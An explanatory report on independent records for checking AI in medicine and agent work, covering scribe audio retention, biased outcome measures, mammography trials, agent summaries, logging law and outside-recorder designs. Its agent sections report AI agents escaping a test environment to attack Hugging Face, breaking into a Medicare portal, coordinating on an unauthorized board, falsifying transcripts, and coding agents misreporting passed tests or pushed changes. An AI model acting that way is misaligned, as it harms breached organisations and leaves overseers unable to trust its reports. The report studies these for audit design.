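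Health services generally rely on doctors to catch the errors when they sign the notes. Ontario's auditor general found accuracy problems in all 20 AI scribes the province had approved, after a test with two simulated conversations, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). The consultant Will Falk told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that these were 2024-era products and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. But CP24 (2026) reported that the auditor also found Ontario did not require users to confirm they had checked the notes.

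In the Davis pilot, doctors left 14.9% of 960 drafts unedited. Some of those drafts may have been perfect, but without the recording, nobody can tell them apart from drafts that the doctor signed without reading. The experiments on automation bias suggest that such lapses are common. An AI checker would not reliably solve this, because *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the companion paper to the scribe census, reports that AI judges tend to overlook omissions.

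### What happens to the audio

Retention periods vary widely. The vendor Twofold discards the audio once it has a transcript. UCLA Health keeps recordings for 14 days, according to the New York Times article, and UCSF Health deletes them within 30. Microsoft keeps audio and transcripts from its Dragon Copilot scribe for up to 90 days. Commure's *Data retention policy* sets a period of six years.

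An auditor may be unable to use the audio even if it is kept for a long time. According to Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs*, nurses can review the transcript but cannot play back the recording. They can therefore check the AI's note only against the AI's transcript. Patients typically can't get the recording either.

Most US hospitals, and perhaps all, delete the transcript once the doctor has finalised the note. This estimate comes from a New England Journal of Medicine article by Goodman and Morgan, which the prostate cancer support group IPCSG summarises in *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025). The estimate is based on conversations with colleagues, because hospitals do not publish their policies.

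NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows an organisation to delete the recording and transcript after a professional signs the summary, unless the organisation needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. The guidance does not require deletion, but it suggests telling patients that the recording will be deleted once the clinician has checked the notes. An organisation that wanted to keep some recordings for audit would have to change that wording.

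### The case for deleting it

Patients tell doctors things they would tell almost nobody else, and some will say less if they know they are being recorded. *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences* (Gerke and Simon, 2025) discusses an invented patient who wants to ask about using cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms, and so refuses to be recorded. When the doctor explains that the practice relies on the software, the patient gives in but never asks the question. Even a complete and accurate recording of that visit would lack the most important fact, which is that the patient wanted to ask about these drugs.

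Consent to recording is often weak. Digital Rights Watch's *Off the Record*, an Australian campaign report, found that fewer than 7% of medical providers who used scribes mentioned them in their privacy policies, and that some clinics refused care to patients who objected. Consent to one use of a recording does not cover every other use. Gerke and Simon describe a US chiropractor whose patients had agreed to be recorded for medical purposes. He used the recordings to coach other chiropractors in selling long courses of treatment, and a court convicted him under the federal wiretap law. A hospital that plans to audit recordings should therefore tell patients beforehand.

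A patient's voice can identify them even after their name is removed from a recording. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* points out that patients also talk about relatives and friends, who have not consented. An archive holding six years of intimate conversations is also a more tempting target for thieves than one holding two weeks.

If a transcript differs from the signed note, a patient's lawyer can use the difference in court. According to IPCSG, hospitals keep transcripts long enough for doctors to edit the notes but destroy them before lawyers would typically sue. The law firm McDermott warns in *All about AI scribes* that a recording a hospital keeps may also count as part of the medical record, in which case state retention rules would apply to it. Doctors also worry that employers will use recordings to discipline them, and they might start talking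 for the recording instead of the patient.

The privacy arguments for deleting recordings are strong, and they apply even if every hospital behaves well. Fear of lawsuits is a weaker reason, because when the note is wrong, deleting the recording protects the hospital and destroys the patient's only proof.

### The case for keeping it

Goodman and Morgan give an invented example of an AI-written note that leaves out important details. A patient describes back pain that is "like fire", hurts to the touch and doesn't get worse with movement. The AI records this as musculoskeletal pain, with a plan for physical therapy. The patient's own words might have suggested shingles without a rash, but a second doctor who reads the note a month later has no reason to think of it.

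Researchers also need recordings to measure how often scribes make such errors with real patients. Scribe companies may keep anonymised conversations to improve their products, while hospitals destroy their own copies. Destroying the hospital's copy is hard to defend on privacy grounds when the company still has the patient's words.

Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026), in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, propose a compromise in which the hospital keeps the audio for a short period with restricted access, checks the quality of the transcripts, and then deletes the audio irreversibly. Auditors would continue to use pseudonymised transcripts. A body independent of the doctors' managers would choose cases at random, with extra cases where the clinical risk is high, and could not pass on its findings for disciplinary use without due process. If a transcript left a question open,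 the verdict would be "insufficient information".

This policy proposal is untested, but the short retention period is a good idea. The hospital with 100,000 notes a year could keep every recording for 30 days, draw its random sample of 299 after the doctors had signed the notes, and have someone listen to the sampled recordings. It would never need to store more than about a twelfth of a year's audio, plus the sample. The listener should work from the audio, not from the transcripts that Misrai and colleagues would keep for longer.

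A complaint can stop a recording from being deleted only if it arrives before the retention period ends, so a short period does not help a patient who discovers a mistake a year later. For later disputes, the hospital could offer patients a copy of the recording, or patients could make their own, which is already common in some specialties, such as oncology, according to the New York Times article. Each patient would then decide how to weigh privacy against keeping evidence.

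### When a correct warning looks wrong

Auditors can use a recording to check whether an AI wrote down what the patient said, but to check an AI's prediction, they look at what happened next. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* explains how these outcomes can mislead them. For example, a model warns that a patient with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays stable, and the warning looks like a false alarm even if it was correct.

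Suppose that a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and that treatment would prevent 45 of the 60 cases among them:

| | Nobody acts on the warnings | Doctors treat the flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients whose blood pressure falls | 60 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Other patients whose blood pressure falls | 40 of 900 | 40 of 900 |
| Share of warnings that look correct | 60% | 15% |
| Share of all cases that the model flagged | 60% | 27% |

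The model is the same in both columns and every blood-pressure reading is accurate, so a better outcome record would not help. The model's measured performance gets worse as it saves more lives.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured this effect by simulation. When they added treatments in response to warnings from a published model based on health records, its measured accuracy dropped sharply although the model had not changed. In further simulations, they raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points. This made the measured share of cases that the model caught off by about 40% in relative terms, and the measured share of warnings that were correct off by about 65%. A hospital that relied on these figures might retrain or abandon a model that was working well.

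Ansari and colleagues propose adding the prevented cases back. In the example, adding the 45 prevented cases to the 15 observed ones restores the 60 correct warnings. In their simulations, this method came close to the true figures. But a real hospital has to estimate the number of prevented cases from the effect of the treatment, and the estimate is wrong if treated and untreated patients differ in some way that nobody recorded. The hospital also needs to know which patients the model flagged and which received treatment. It could instead withhold the warnings from randomly chosen patients, which gives a clean comparison but may put those patients at risk.

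The distortion can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors stop treatment for that reason, the death seems to confirm the prediction. Selective testing has a similar effect. Suppose 50 patients in 1,000 have a disease, and an AI flags 60 patients, of whom 30 have it. If doctors test only the flagged patients, the laboratory's records contain only those 30 cases, so the AI appears to have caught every case when it missed 20. The laboratory is independent of the AI and its results are correct, but its records are incomplete because the AI's flags determined who was tested.

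### Cancers found between screenings

Breast screening has the same problem, because only women with a suspicious mammogram go on to further tests. But cancer registers can reveal cancers that screening missed. A woman with a missed cancer may later notice a lump and see a doctor. A pathologist then examines the tissue, and the diagnosis goes into the register. None of these steps depends on the AI's score, so a low score can't keep the cancer out of the register. Doctors call cancers found between one screening and the next "interval cancers".

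Counting cancers that were not found at screening makes a large difference to the results. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study of screening originally done without AI, found that two radiologists together had detected 73.9% of the cancers known after two years of follow-up. The screening service's own results would not have shown the rest. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports a test of an AI on old mammograms. The AI gave its highest risk score to 92.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 40.0% of the interval cancers, which were diagnosed between screenings. For all the cancers together, the figure was 79.9%.

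The best test so far is a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In one group, AI sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of these mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis that found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, with the same rate of false positives. These results were encouraging, but the analysis did not include data on the cancers that screening had missed in either group.

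Gommers and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

With AI, the increase in cancers found at screening was much larger than the decrease in cancers found later. For every 100 cancers in the comparison group, about 74 were found at screening and 26 later. In an AI group of the same size, the numbers would be about 95 and 23, or 21 more at screening and only three fewer afterwards. Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced after the follow-up ended, and others might never have caused harm. The trial gives no sign that AI led radiologists to miss more cancers, but it does not show whether they missed fewer.

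An interval cancer in the register may be the result of a mistake at screening, but some tumours grow after the screening or don't show up on the image. To find out which happened, radiologists have to look at the stored mammogram again.

### Unaided doctors as a comparison

Another way to check an AI is to compare it with doctors who work without it, but this comparison is less useful if using AI has made those doctors worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 Polish study of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 endoscopists performed without AI. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies from before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those from after they had used AI routinely in other procedures.

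A fall of a fifth would be serious, but the study can't establish that AI caused it. It compared different patients at different times, so a change in the patients or in the endoscopists' workload could have caused the fall instead. The study was also small, with nineteen endoscopists.

If the decline is real, it would make an AI look better than it is. Suppose these endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures with AI, the same rate they had achieved alone at the start. Compared with their current unaided rate of 22.4%, the AI would appear to add six percentage points. An organisation can guard against this by recording performance before it introduces the AI. A national register may already have the figures. Norway's, for example, tracks the share of colonoscopies in which doctors find a polyp of at least 5 mm, according to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence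 in colonoscopy*.

### Can outcomes replace records of single decisions?

The Swedish trial could be taken to suggest that recordings and other records of single decisions are unnecessary, because what matters is whether patients do better. Outcomes reflect how good the judgment was, which an accurate record of a decision does not, and a cancer register intrudes on patients much less than a microphone in the consulting room.

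This is largely right for breast screening. Thousands of women go through the same procedure, other people record the cancers whether or not the AI flagged them, and randomisation provided a fair comparison. Few uses of AI have all these advantages. Ansari and colleagues note that without a comparison group, better outcomes might be due to the season or to a change in care other than the AI, and a lack of improvement might mean only that doctors ignored the AI.

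Outcomes are also a poor way to find errors in notes. If ten notes in 100,000 leave out a serious drug allergy and one of those ten patients later receives the drug, the hospital has one extra reaction in a year, which no statistician could distinguish from ordinary variation. Someone who compared the allergy entries with the recordings could find all ten omissions before anyone was hurt. Some outcomes, such as interval cancers, also take months or years to appear, and by then the vendor may have replaced the software.

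Finally, an average can't settle a dispute about what one patient told the doctor. Even the correction for prevented harm needs a record of each warning and treatment. Hospitals should use outcomes to judge whether an AI's advice is good overall, and keep records of individual decisions where they need to find or explain a particular error.

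## AI agents in use: what investigators had, what rules require and what could be adopted

A doctor who signs an AI-written note has at least heard the conversation, but a developer who leaves a coding agent to work on a task sees none of the steps and often relies on the summary the agent writes at the end. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of the work these summaries cover by comparing them with the logs of 5,851 sessions that developers had recorded in their own projects. The sessions contained 355,942 tool calls.

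On average, a summary mentioned 9.4% of the actions in its session. A language model given only the summary recovered about a fifth of the log when asked to list the actions by type. Where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, the share left out of the summaries was only 1.6 percentage points higher than elsewhere, so missing detail in a summary is a poor indicator of bad work.

The 9.4% is less bad than it sounds, because the researchers matched each claim in a summary to at most one action. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical summary made four claims, which could cover at most 7% of the actions even if one claim described a change to 20 files. Many of the other actions were presumably routine, such as opening a file to read it.

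Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also report that one of their two checks on the method failed. When simple rules could not match a claim to the log, the researchers used a language model to judge whether the log supported it. On a sample of 99 such claims, the model found support for 67% and a person for 36%, and the two agreed little more often than by chance. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion about how many claims were false. They argue that a lenient model can only make summaries look more complete, so 9.4% is if anything too high, but the limit of one action per claim lowers the figure.

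Some of the cases they read by hand are more worrying than the average. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log contained only text searches through the test files. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its log contained no such command. An auditor would still need a second record to be sure. These logs came from the agents' own software, and Dai and colleagues found that such software can drop calls.

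When an agent abandoned its original plan, its summary also tended to resemble the plan more than the log, whereas summaries of sessions that followed the plan usually resembled the log at least as closely as the plan. Summaries are therefore least informative about sessions in which the agent did something unexpected.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The models, running as agents, escaped their test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers.

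Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its monitoring software had flagged a pattern in its own security data. By 16 July the company had a log of more than 17,000 events but still did not know which model was responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face a day later, after contacting the company. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to related activity as early as 27 June. Staff traced that alert to an evaluation, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

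*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from a later Hugging Face timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions. To build it, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from a third party's server and matched them with its own platform logs. The recovered logs had a poor chain of custody because the agents had had full control of that server, but the match with Hugging Face's own records makes the timeline credible.

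Outside investigators had much more material, but all of it came from OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of the investigators work for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorized message board. They could ask OpenAI for more data but could not search its systems themselves.

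The selection of transcripts shows why it matters where a list of records comes from. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it supplied 1,196 from a broader search, some of which they already had. To test whether the set was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, but that gaps in many transcripts left them with a record of only a little over 90% of it. The test was sensible, but it could not reveal activity missing from both the transcripts and the message board.

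Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The choice was awkward because about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The AI readers once overlooked a large amount of data and once invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an AI reader suggested that a colleague had been too harsh on an agent that had approval "from the board", which Semafor explains was the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

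The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the AI readers had produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They could not rule out having missed errors, or even deliberate deception by the AI readers. They also thought that without AI they could not have done the work in the time available.

Hall and Thompson give some idea of how reliable AI readers are on easier material. They tested several models on transcripts people had already labelled. When the strongest models wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless transcripts, they caught nearly all the cases where an agent had cheated on its task and about 80% of those where it had deliberately underperformed. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts involved deliberate underperformance, an AI reader with those rates would flag 80 of them along with 495 harmless ones. This is good enough to estimate how common a problem is, but the 20 missed cases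 could include the worst.

Some agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts and could not rule out larger ones. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board in any important way, but could not rule this out. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it.

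The investigators also had less access than METR considers necessary. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists METR's requirements, which include complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to run every model involved. OpenAI let the investigators question nine of its researchers in some depth, but it had deactivated the main model. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

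The investigation is good evidence of how the agents behaved, because the investigators tested their data and were frank about its gaps. But they were outsiders relying on OpenAI's own records. Hugging Face's platform logs, which OpenAI did not write, could be used to check their findings further.

### A breach found 54 days later

The month before, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on Australia's spending on medicines had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Stone (2026) gives the dates in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*. The agent got in on 18 June. OpenAI says it discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later. It notified the government on 10 September through a general public inbox. The government has found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

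By then OpenAI was reviewing its agents' past internet activity, and its chief executive said there were petabytes of logs to work through. Evidence of a break-in can therefore be in a log for weeks before anyone finds it. The government learned of the breach from OpenAI, so whatever records the portal kept had evidently not alerted officials to it.

Stone argues that AI companies hold almost all the evidence an affected organization needs. The Hugging Face case supports this only in part. Hugging Face could reconstruct much of what happened on its own systems, but it needed OpenAI to identify the agents and explain their assigned task. An organization that an agent might break into should therefore keep and monitor its own logs, even if it never uses AI agents.

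### Logging rules and the second writer

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known legal rules on logs for AI systems. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow "automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. An amendment in July 2026 postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that only pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

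Zhao notes that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A company could probably comply with a log that the agent's own harness writes. Another article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs for at least six months. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) describes this as short compared with how long lawsuits last and how long intruders can go unnoticed. The EU has also withdrawn a proposed directive that would have made it easier for victims to show that an AI system caused their loss.

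Two technical standards may add detail to these rules:

| Rule or standard | Status in September 2026 | Requires a writer other than the audited system? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Law, but the duty applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging | Final draft | Unclear |
| prEN 18229-1, a European standard that covers logging | Awaiting approval | Unclear |
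| Internet draft on agent identity | Early working draft | For permissions, but not for the log |

The two entries are marked "unclear" because Zhao could not read either standard. Companies planning for the 2027 deadline may therefore have trouble finding out what the standards will require.

The internet draft comes closest to requiring a second writer. Staff of OpenAI and the identity company Okta helped write its earlier version, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, adopted it and replaced it with a new draft in September. The draft applies existing login and permission standards to agents instead of inventing new ones.

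Under these standards, a separate authorization server issues each permission, as in Zhao's email example. According to Zhao, a confirmation in the agent's own interface does not count as authorization under the draft. For the log itself, the draft requires only that records be tamper-evident, and such a log can still be incomplete. API Evangelist, a website about software interfaces, lists the required contents, which include the agent's identity, the person it acts for and the decision on its request. Zhao points out that these contents do not include details such as an email's recipient. An auditor might therefore learn that an agent had permission to send an email, but not where it went.

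Zhao proposes that standards require each organization to name a second writer for every type of consequential action and routinely compare that writer's record with the agent's. This would be fairly easy for payments and email, where a second writer usually exists already, but much harder for advice.

### Four kinds of agent work

Election audits are workable largely because officials can list the ballots, people can agree on what they show, and there is time and a legal way to correct a wrong result. How far these features carry over to agents depends on the type of work:

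| Agent's work | Existing outside record | Would two people agree on it? | Time to check | Way to correct an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Bank's list of transfers | Yes | Before the money leaves | Stop the payment, or ask for a refund |
| External email | Mail server's delivery log | Yes for the recipient, less often for the content | Before delivery | Little can be done after delivery |
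| Changes to code | Code host's history and test results | Yes for what changed, less often for its quality | Before release | Restore the earlier version |
| Research or advice | At most, a list of the pages the agent opened | Often not | Before anyone relies on it | Do the work again |

Among an agent's actions, payments are the most like ballots. The bank records every payment, provided that the agent can pay only from accounts whose statements the auditor receives. If the agent also has a company card, the auditor needs the card issuer's statement too.

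Email is nearly as easy to record, but checking it afterwards is less useful because nobody can reliably take back a message. Zhao suggests that the mail server check for a person's permission before delivering anything. One permission can cover several documents for one recipient, since a person who has to approve every email may stop reading them. The server can store a hash of each attachment, which is enough to prove which file the agent sent, but someone has to read a copy to find out whether it contained a client's secrets. Storing every email would create a privacy problem, so Zhao recommends keeping only the details needed to check the claim.

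Records kept by a code host, the service that stores a team's shared project, could have settled several of the doubtful claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found. They show whether an agent sent its changes or opened a request for review. If the host runs the tests on its own machines, a developer doesn't need to trust the agent's report that they passed, as long as the agent can't edit the tests or turn them off.

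The host has no record of what the agent did on the developer's computer before it sent the changes, and some commands are hard to undo. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, 1,148 actions, or 0.3%, matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting whole folders or overwriting the project's shared history. A team can set the host to refuse overwrites of the shared history, but it needs a separate backup to recover a folder that existed only on the developer's computer.

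Research and advice lack a comparable record. Suppose a company asks an agent to compare ten suppliers, and the agent recommends one. The company's network log might show that the agent opened only three of their websites, which would be evidence of poor effort. If it opened all ten, the log would not show whether it compared them fairly. Checking the quotations in the agent's report would catch invented sources, but not a relevant fact that the agent ignored.

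Intent is just as hard to establish, even with unusually good records. Hugging Face concluded from the agents' actions that they had attacked it to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues, who could also read the agents' reasoning, thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. More evidence supports the second explanation, but the agents wrote that evidence, and outside records such as a bank's or a mail server's could not show motive any better.

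When an agent gives advice, an organization can still create an independent record by having a person do a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the agent's work, as a hospital can with mammograms. This works best for questions with a definite answer. If two experts would often recommend different suppliers, for example, a person's disagreement with the agent is weak evidence that the agent was wrong.

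### Designs for recording agents from outside

Some researchers propose recording each agent as it works, rather than relying on records that happen to exist. *Auditable Agents* reports tests of Aegis, a program that examines every tool call before it takes effect. Aegis can allow the call, block it or hold it for a person to review, and it keeps a signed record of the decision. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The typical delay was 8.3 milliseconds, compared with the 1 to 30 seconds that a model usually takes to respond.

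These results make a checkpoint look practical, but 48 chosen attacks are a small test. According to the paper, the record also identifies the agent that made a call more reliably than it identifies the chain of people and agents behind it. If one agent asks a second to send an email, the auditor may see only the second agent.

The same paper describes a fallback for when logs are missing. The method hides a statistical pattern in the text that each agent writes, so that an auditor with the right key can work out which agent wrote which passage. In tests on the joint output of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly, but only 21% to 24% after the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers. Even when the method works, it cannot establish whether an agent followed a policy, and it cannot repair an altered record.

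HANSARD, a more ambitious design by Sardianos and colleagues, places separate recording programs at five points: when an agent calls its model, uses a tool, sends a message to another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task. The recorders number the events at each point. If the record of tool calls goes from 41 to 43, an auditor knows that call 42 is missing, which a seal on the agent's own log would not reveal. Before the system starts work, its operator publishes a list of what it will and will not record, so that an investigator can tell whether a missing record never existed or has disappeared.

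The design also limits what investigators may conclude from weak evidence. With a sealed record from one recorder, they may only describe what happened. To claim that an agent caused the harm, they must rerun the events without that agent's contribution and check whether the harm still occurs. To name a responsible person or company, they also need matching records from independent recorders in separate organizations. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI and Hugging Face each held records, but the outside investigators could not have rerun the events because OpenAI had deactivated the main model.

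Sardianos and colleagues have designed the HANSARD architecture but have not built it, and they do not know whether it would be affordable at the volume of a real business. Rerunning events may be impossible with a commercial model that its vendor changes without notice, in which case they would make no claim about the cause. The numbering would not reveal an action that an agent takes through a route no recorder covers, because that action never receives a number. An operator would therefore have to list every such route before claiming that its record was complete.

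## What independent records cost and when they are worth it

Sardianos and colleagues do not know what their HANSARD design would cost in a real business. Elections and breast screening have used second records for years, so their budgets provide firmer figures. The costs come from making the record, keeping it safe and checking it, and sometimes from handling cases without the AI so that it can't influence the result.

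### Making the record

The price of paper voting records is unusually clear in India because the country added them to electronic voting. According to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves procurement of Voter Verifiable Paper Audit Trail Units*, the government approved 1,615,000 paper trail units for the 2019 general election at 19,650 rupees each, for a total of 31.7 billion rupees, or about $490 million at the time. Roughly 610 million people voted, so the paper trail cost about 80 cents per vote, and less if later elections reuse the units.

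An independent record can also be the cheaper option. PA Post's *Study* describes an analysis of Pennsylvania's counties in which hand-marked ballots cost $12.51 per voter, compared with $23.35 for touchscreens that print a ballot. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Hand-Marked Paper Ballot System to Cost Georgia Taxpayers over $200 Million* gives the opposite result, with hand-marked ballots costing up to $224 million over ten years and touchscreens $150 million. That office was urging lawmakers to choose touchscreens, so its estimate should be treated with some caution. A cost memo published by GeorgiaPol (2019) puts the initial equipment for hand-marked ballots at $43 million to $60 million. It also allows a recurring printing cost of 55 cents per ballot, or $2.75 million for each election with five million voters.

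### Keeping it safe

Storing recordings costs very little. A 15-minute consultation recorded at a quality adequate for speech takes up about 3.6 megabytes, so a hospital with 100,000 consultations a year would need 360 gigabytes. At an assumed price of 2.5 cents per gigabyte a month, storing a full year's recordings would cost $9 a month. The outside ledger that Dai and colleagues built for coding agents also needed little more space than the logs it checked.

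Protecting the recordings costs much more than storing them. Suppose thieves have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of stealing the archive, and each stolen recording does $500 of harm. With 100,000 recordings, the expected harm is $50,000 a year. If the hospital deletes recordings after 30 days, it holds about a twelfth as many at any time, and the expected harm falls to about $4,200. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that how long a hospital keeps recordings matters more than the price of disks.

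Some privacy harms can't sensibly be given a monetary value. If a patient stays silent about drug use because a microphone is on, the hospital can't make up for it by saving money elsewhere. It is better to let patients refuse recording, even if that leaves some gaps in the record.

If a recording helps an injured patient win $200,000 from a hospital, the money is a transfer to someone the hospital harmed, although the hospital's accountants will see it as a cost of keeping recordings. The injury would have happened without the recording, which only affected who paid for it. The real legal costs of keeping recordings are lawyers' fees and the staff time needed to answer requests for recordings.

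### Checking it

In 2017, Arapahoe County in Colorado spent about $500 to retrieve and audit 516 ballots, according to Verified Voting. That is about a dollar per ballot checked, or half a cent for each of the 93,000 ballots cast. The figure excludes storing the ballots, printing identification numbers on them, and developing the software. Lovato's *Risk Limiting Audits Practical Application* reports that federal grants for developing such audits totaled $1,463,074 in 2010, but other states can now use the results.

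A statewide audit programme has costs beyond examining ballots. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2025) estimates that the state would spend $77,000 on software and a consultant for risk-limiting audits in the first year, and $51,000 a year from the third. Counties would pay their own staff. After a pilot, Harford County estimated its cost at up to $9,100. If all 24 local boards spent that much, the total would be about $218,000.

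Close contests cost more to audit. At Arapahoe's price and with the department's sample sizes, checking a contest with a 5-point margin would cost about $2,300, and one with a half-point margin about $229,000. The way ballots are filed also affects the cost. *Risk Limiting Audits*, a guide from the International Foundation for Electoral Systems, notes that auditing 10,000 ballots in 20 batches may be simpler than finding 1,000 ballots scattered across hundreds of batches.

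Checking is more expensive when it requires an expert. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, studied Norway's breast screening programme, where two radiologists independently read every mammogram. A reading took 41 seconds on average, but they allowed a minute to be safe and estimated that the second reading of 247,122 examinations took 3.3 years of one radiologist's working time. This was about 4.5% of the radiologists' total workload at the country's breast centres.

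*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) puts the staff cost of one reading in the UK at £25.11. An AI reading cost £5.91, of which £2.02 was the licence fee and £3.89 was for running and overseeing the system.

The British price and the Norwegian times are hard to reconcile. Hill and Roadevin use an average radiologist's salary of £113,962, which is about £1.50 a minute over the 1,260 working hours a year that Hovda and colleagues assume. The British price also covers arbitration and temporary staff, but even if these tripled the cost, a one-minute reading would come to £4.50. A human reading might therefore be cheaper than the AI, and a health service should time its own staff before deciding that it can't afford a human reading.

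### Treating some patients without the AI

Hospitals use risk scores to decide which patients to treat, and must update the scores as their patients change. But treatment prevents some of the harm a score predicts, so a score retrained on treated patients would underestimate their risk.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose choosing a random group of patients whose doctors don't see the score. These patients still get the usual care, and their outcomes are an independent record of what happens without the AI. The hospital trains the new score on this group and uses it for everyone else. The total cost is

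ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

The terms are:

- N is the total number of patients, and n is the number in the group without the score.
- k₁ is the average cost per patient without the score.
- k₂(n) is the average cost per patient with a score trained on n patients. It falls as n grows, but each extra patient helps less than the one before.

"Cost" can mean money, deaths or cases of a disease. In an invented example, a hospital has 100,000 patients, and 5% of those without the score have a complication, so k₁ is 0.05. With the score, the rate is 0.03 + 5/n, where 0.03 is the rate even with a perfect score and 5/n is the extra risk from training on limited data.

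| Patients without the score | Complications among them | Complications among the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 7,992 | 7,997 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3,465 | 3,515 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 2,945 | 3,195 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 2,420 | 3,420 |
| 50,000 | 2,500 | 1,505 | 4,005 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

If the group is empty, the hospital has no data to build the new score from. With 100 patients, the new score is so inaccurate that it does more harm than having no score. Enlarging the group helps at first, but beyond 5,000 patients the score hardly improves, and every patient added to the group loses the benefit of being scored.

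For these numbers, the formula simplifies to 2,995 + 0.02n + 500,000/n. The second term is the harm from withholding the score, and the third is the harm from training on too little data. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at n = 5,000, where each is 100. With four times as many patients, the best group size only doubles to 10,000, so the group's share of patients falls from 5% to 2.5%.

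Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied the method to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimated the best group size at 10,271, with a 90% confidence interval of 8,103 to 12,438. A second method gave 13,313, but the expected number of cases was almost the same (8,164 compared with 8,172), so the exact size matters little. They advise erring towards a slightly larger group, because the expected harm can rise faster when the group is too small. They had no access to the original patient data and used synthetic data to estimate how the score improves with training.

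The people in the group face a higher risk of harm so that everyone else can benefit. In the invented example, 250 of them have complications, compared with about 155 if they had received the new score. For pre-eclampsia, the published figures imply roughly 15 to 35 extra cases in the group over five years. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that without such a group, the whole population gets a worse score. They acknowledge that in some settings, withholding a score from even one person is unacceptable. The method is easier to defend for conditions such as tooth decay, where usual care works well and a mistake seldom threatens life.

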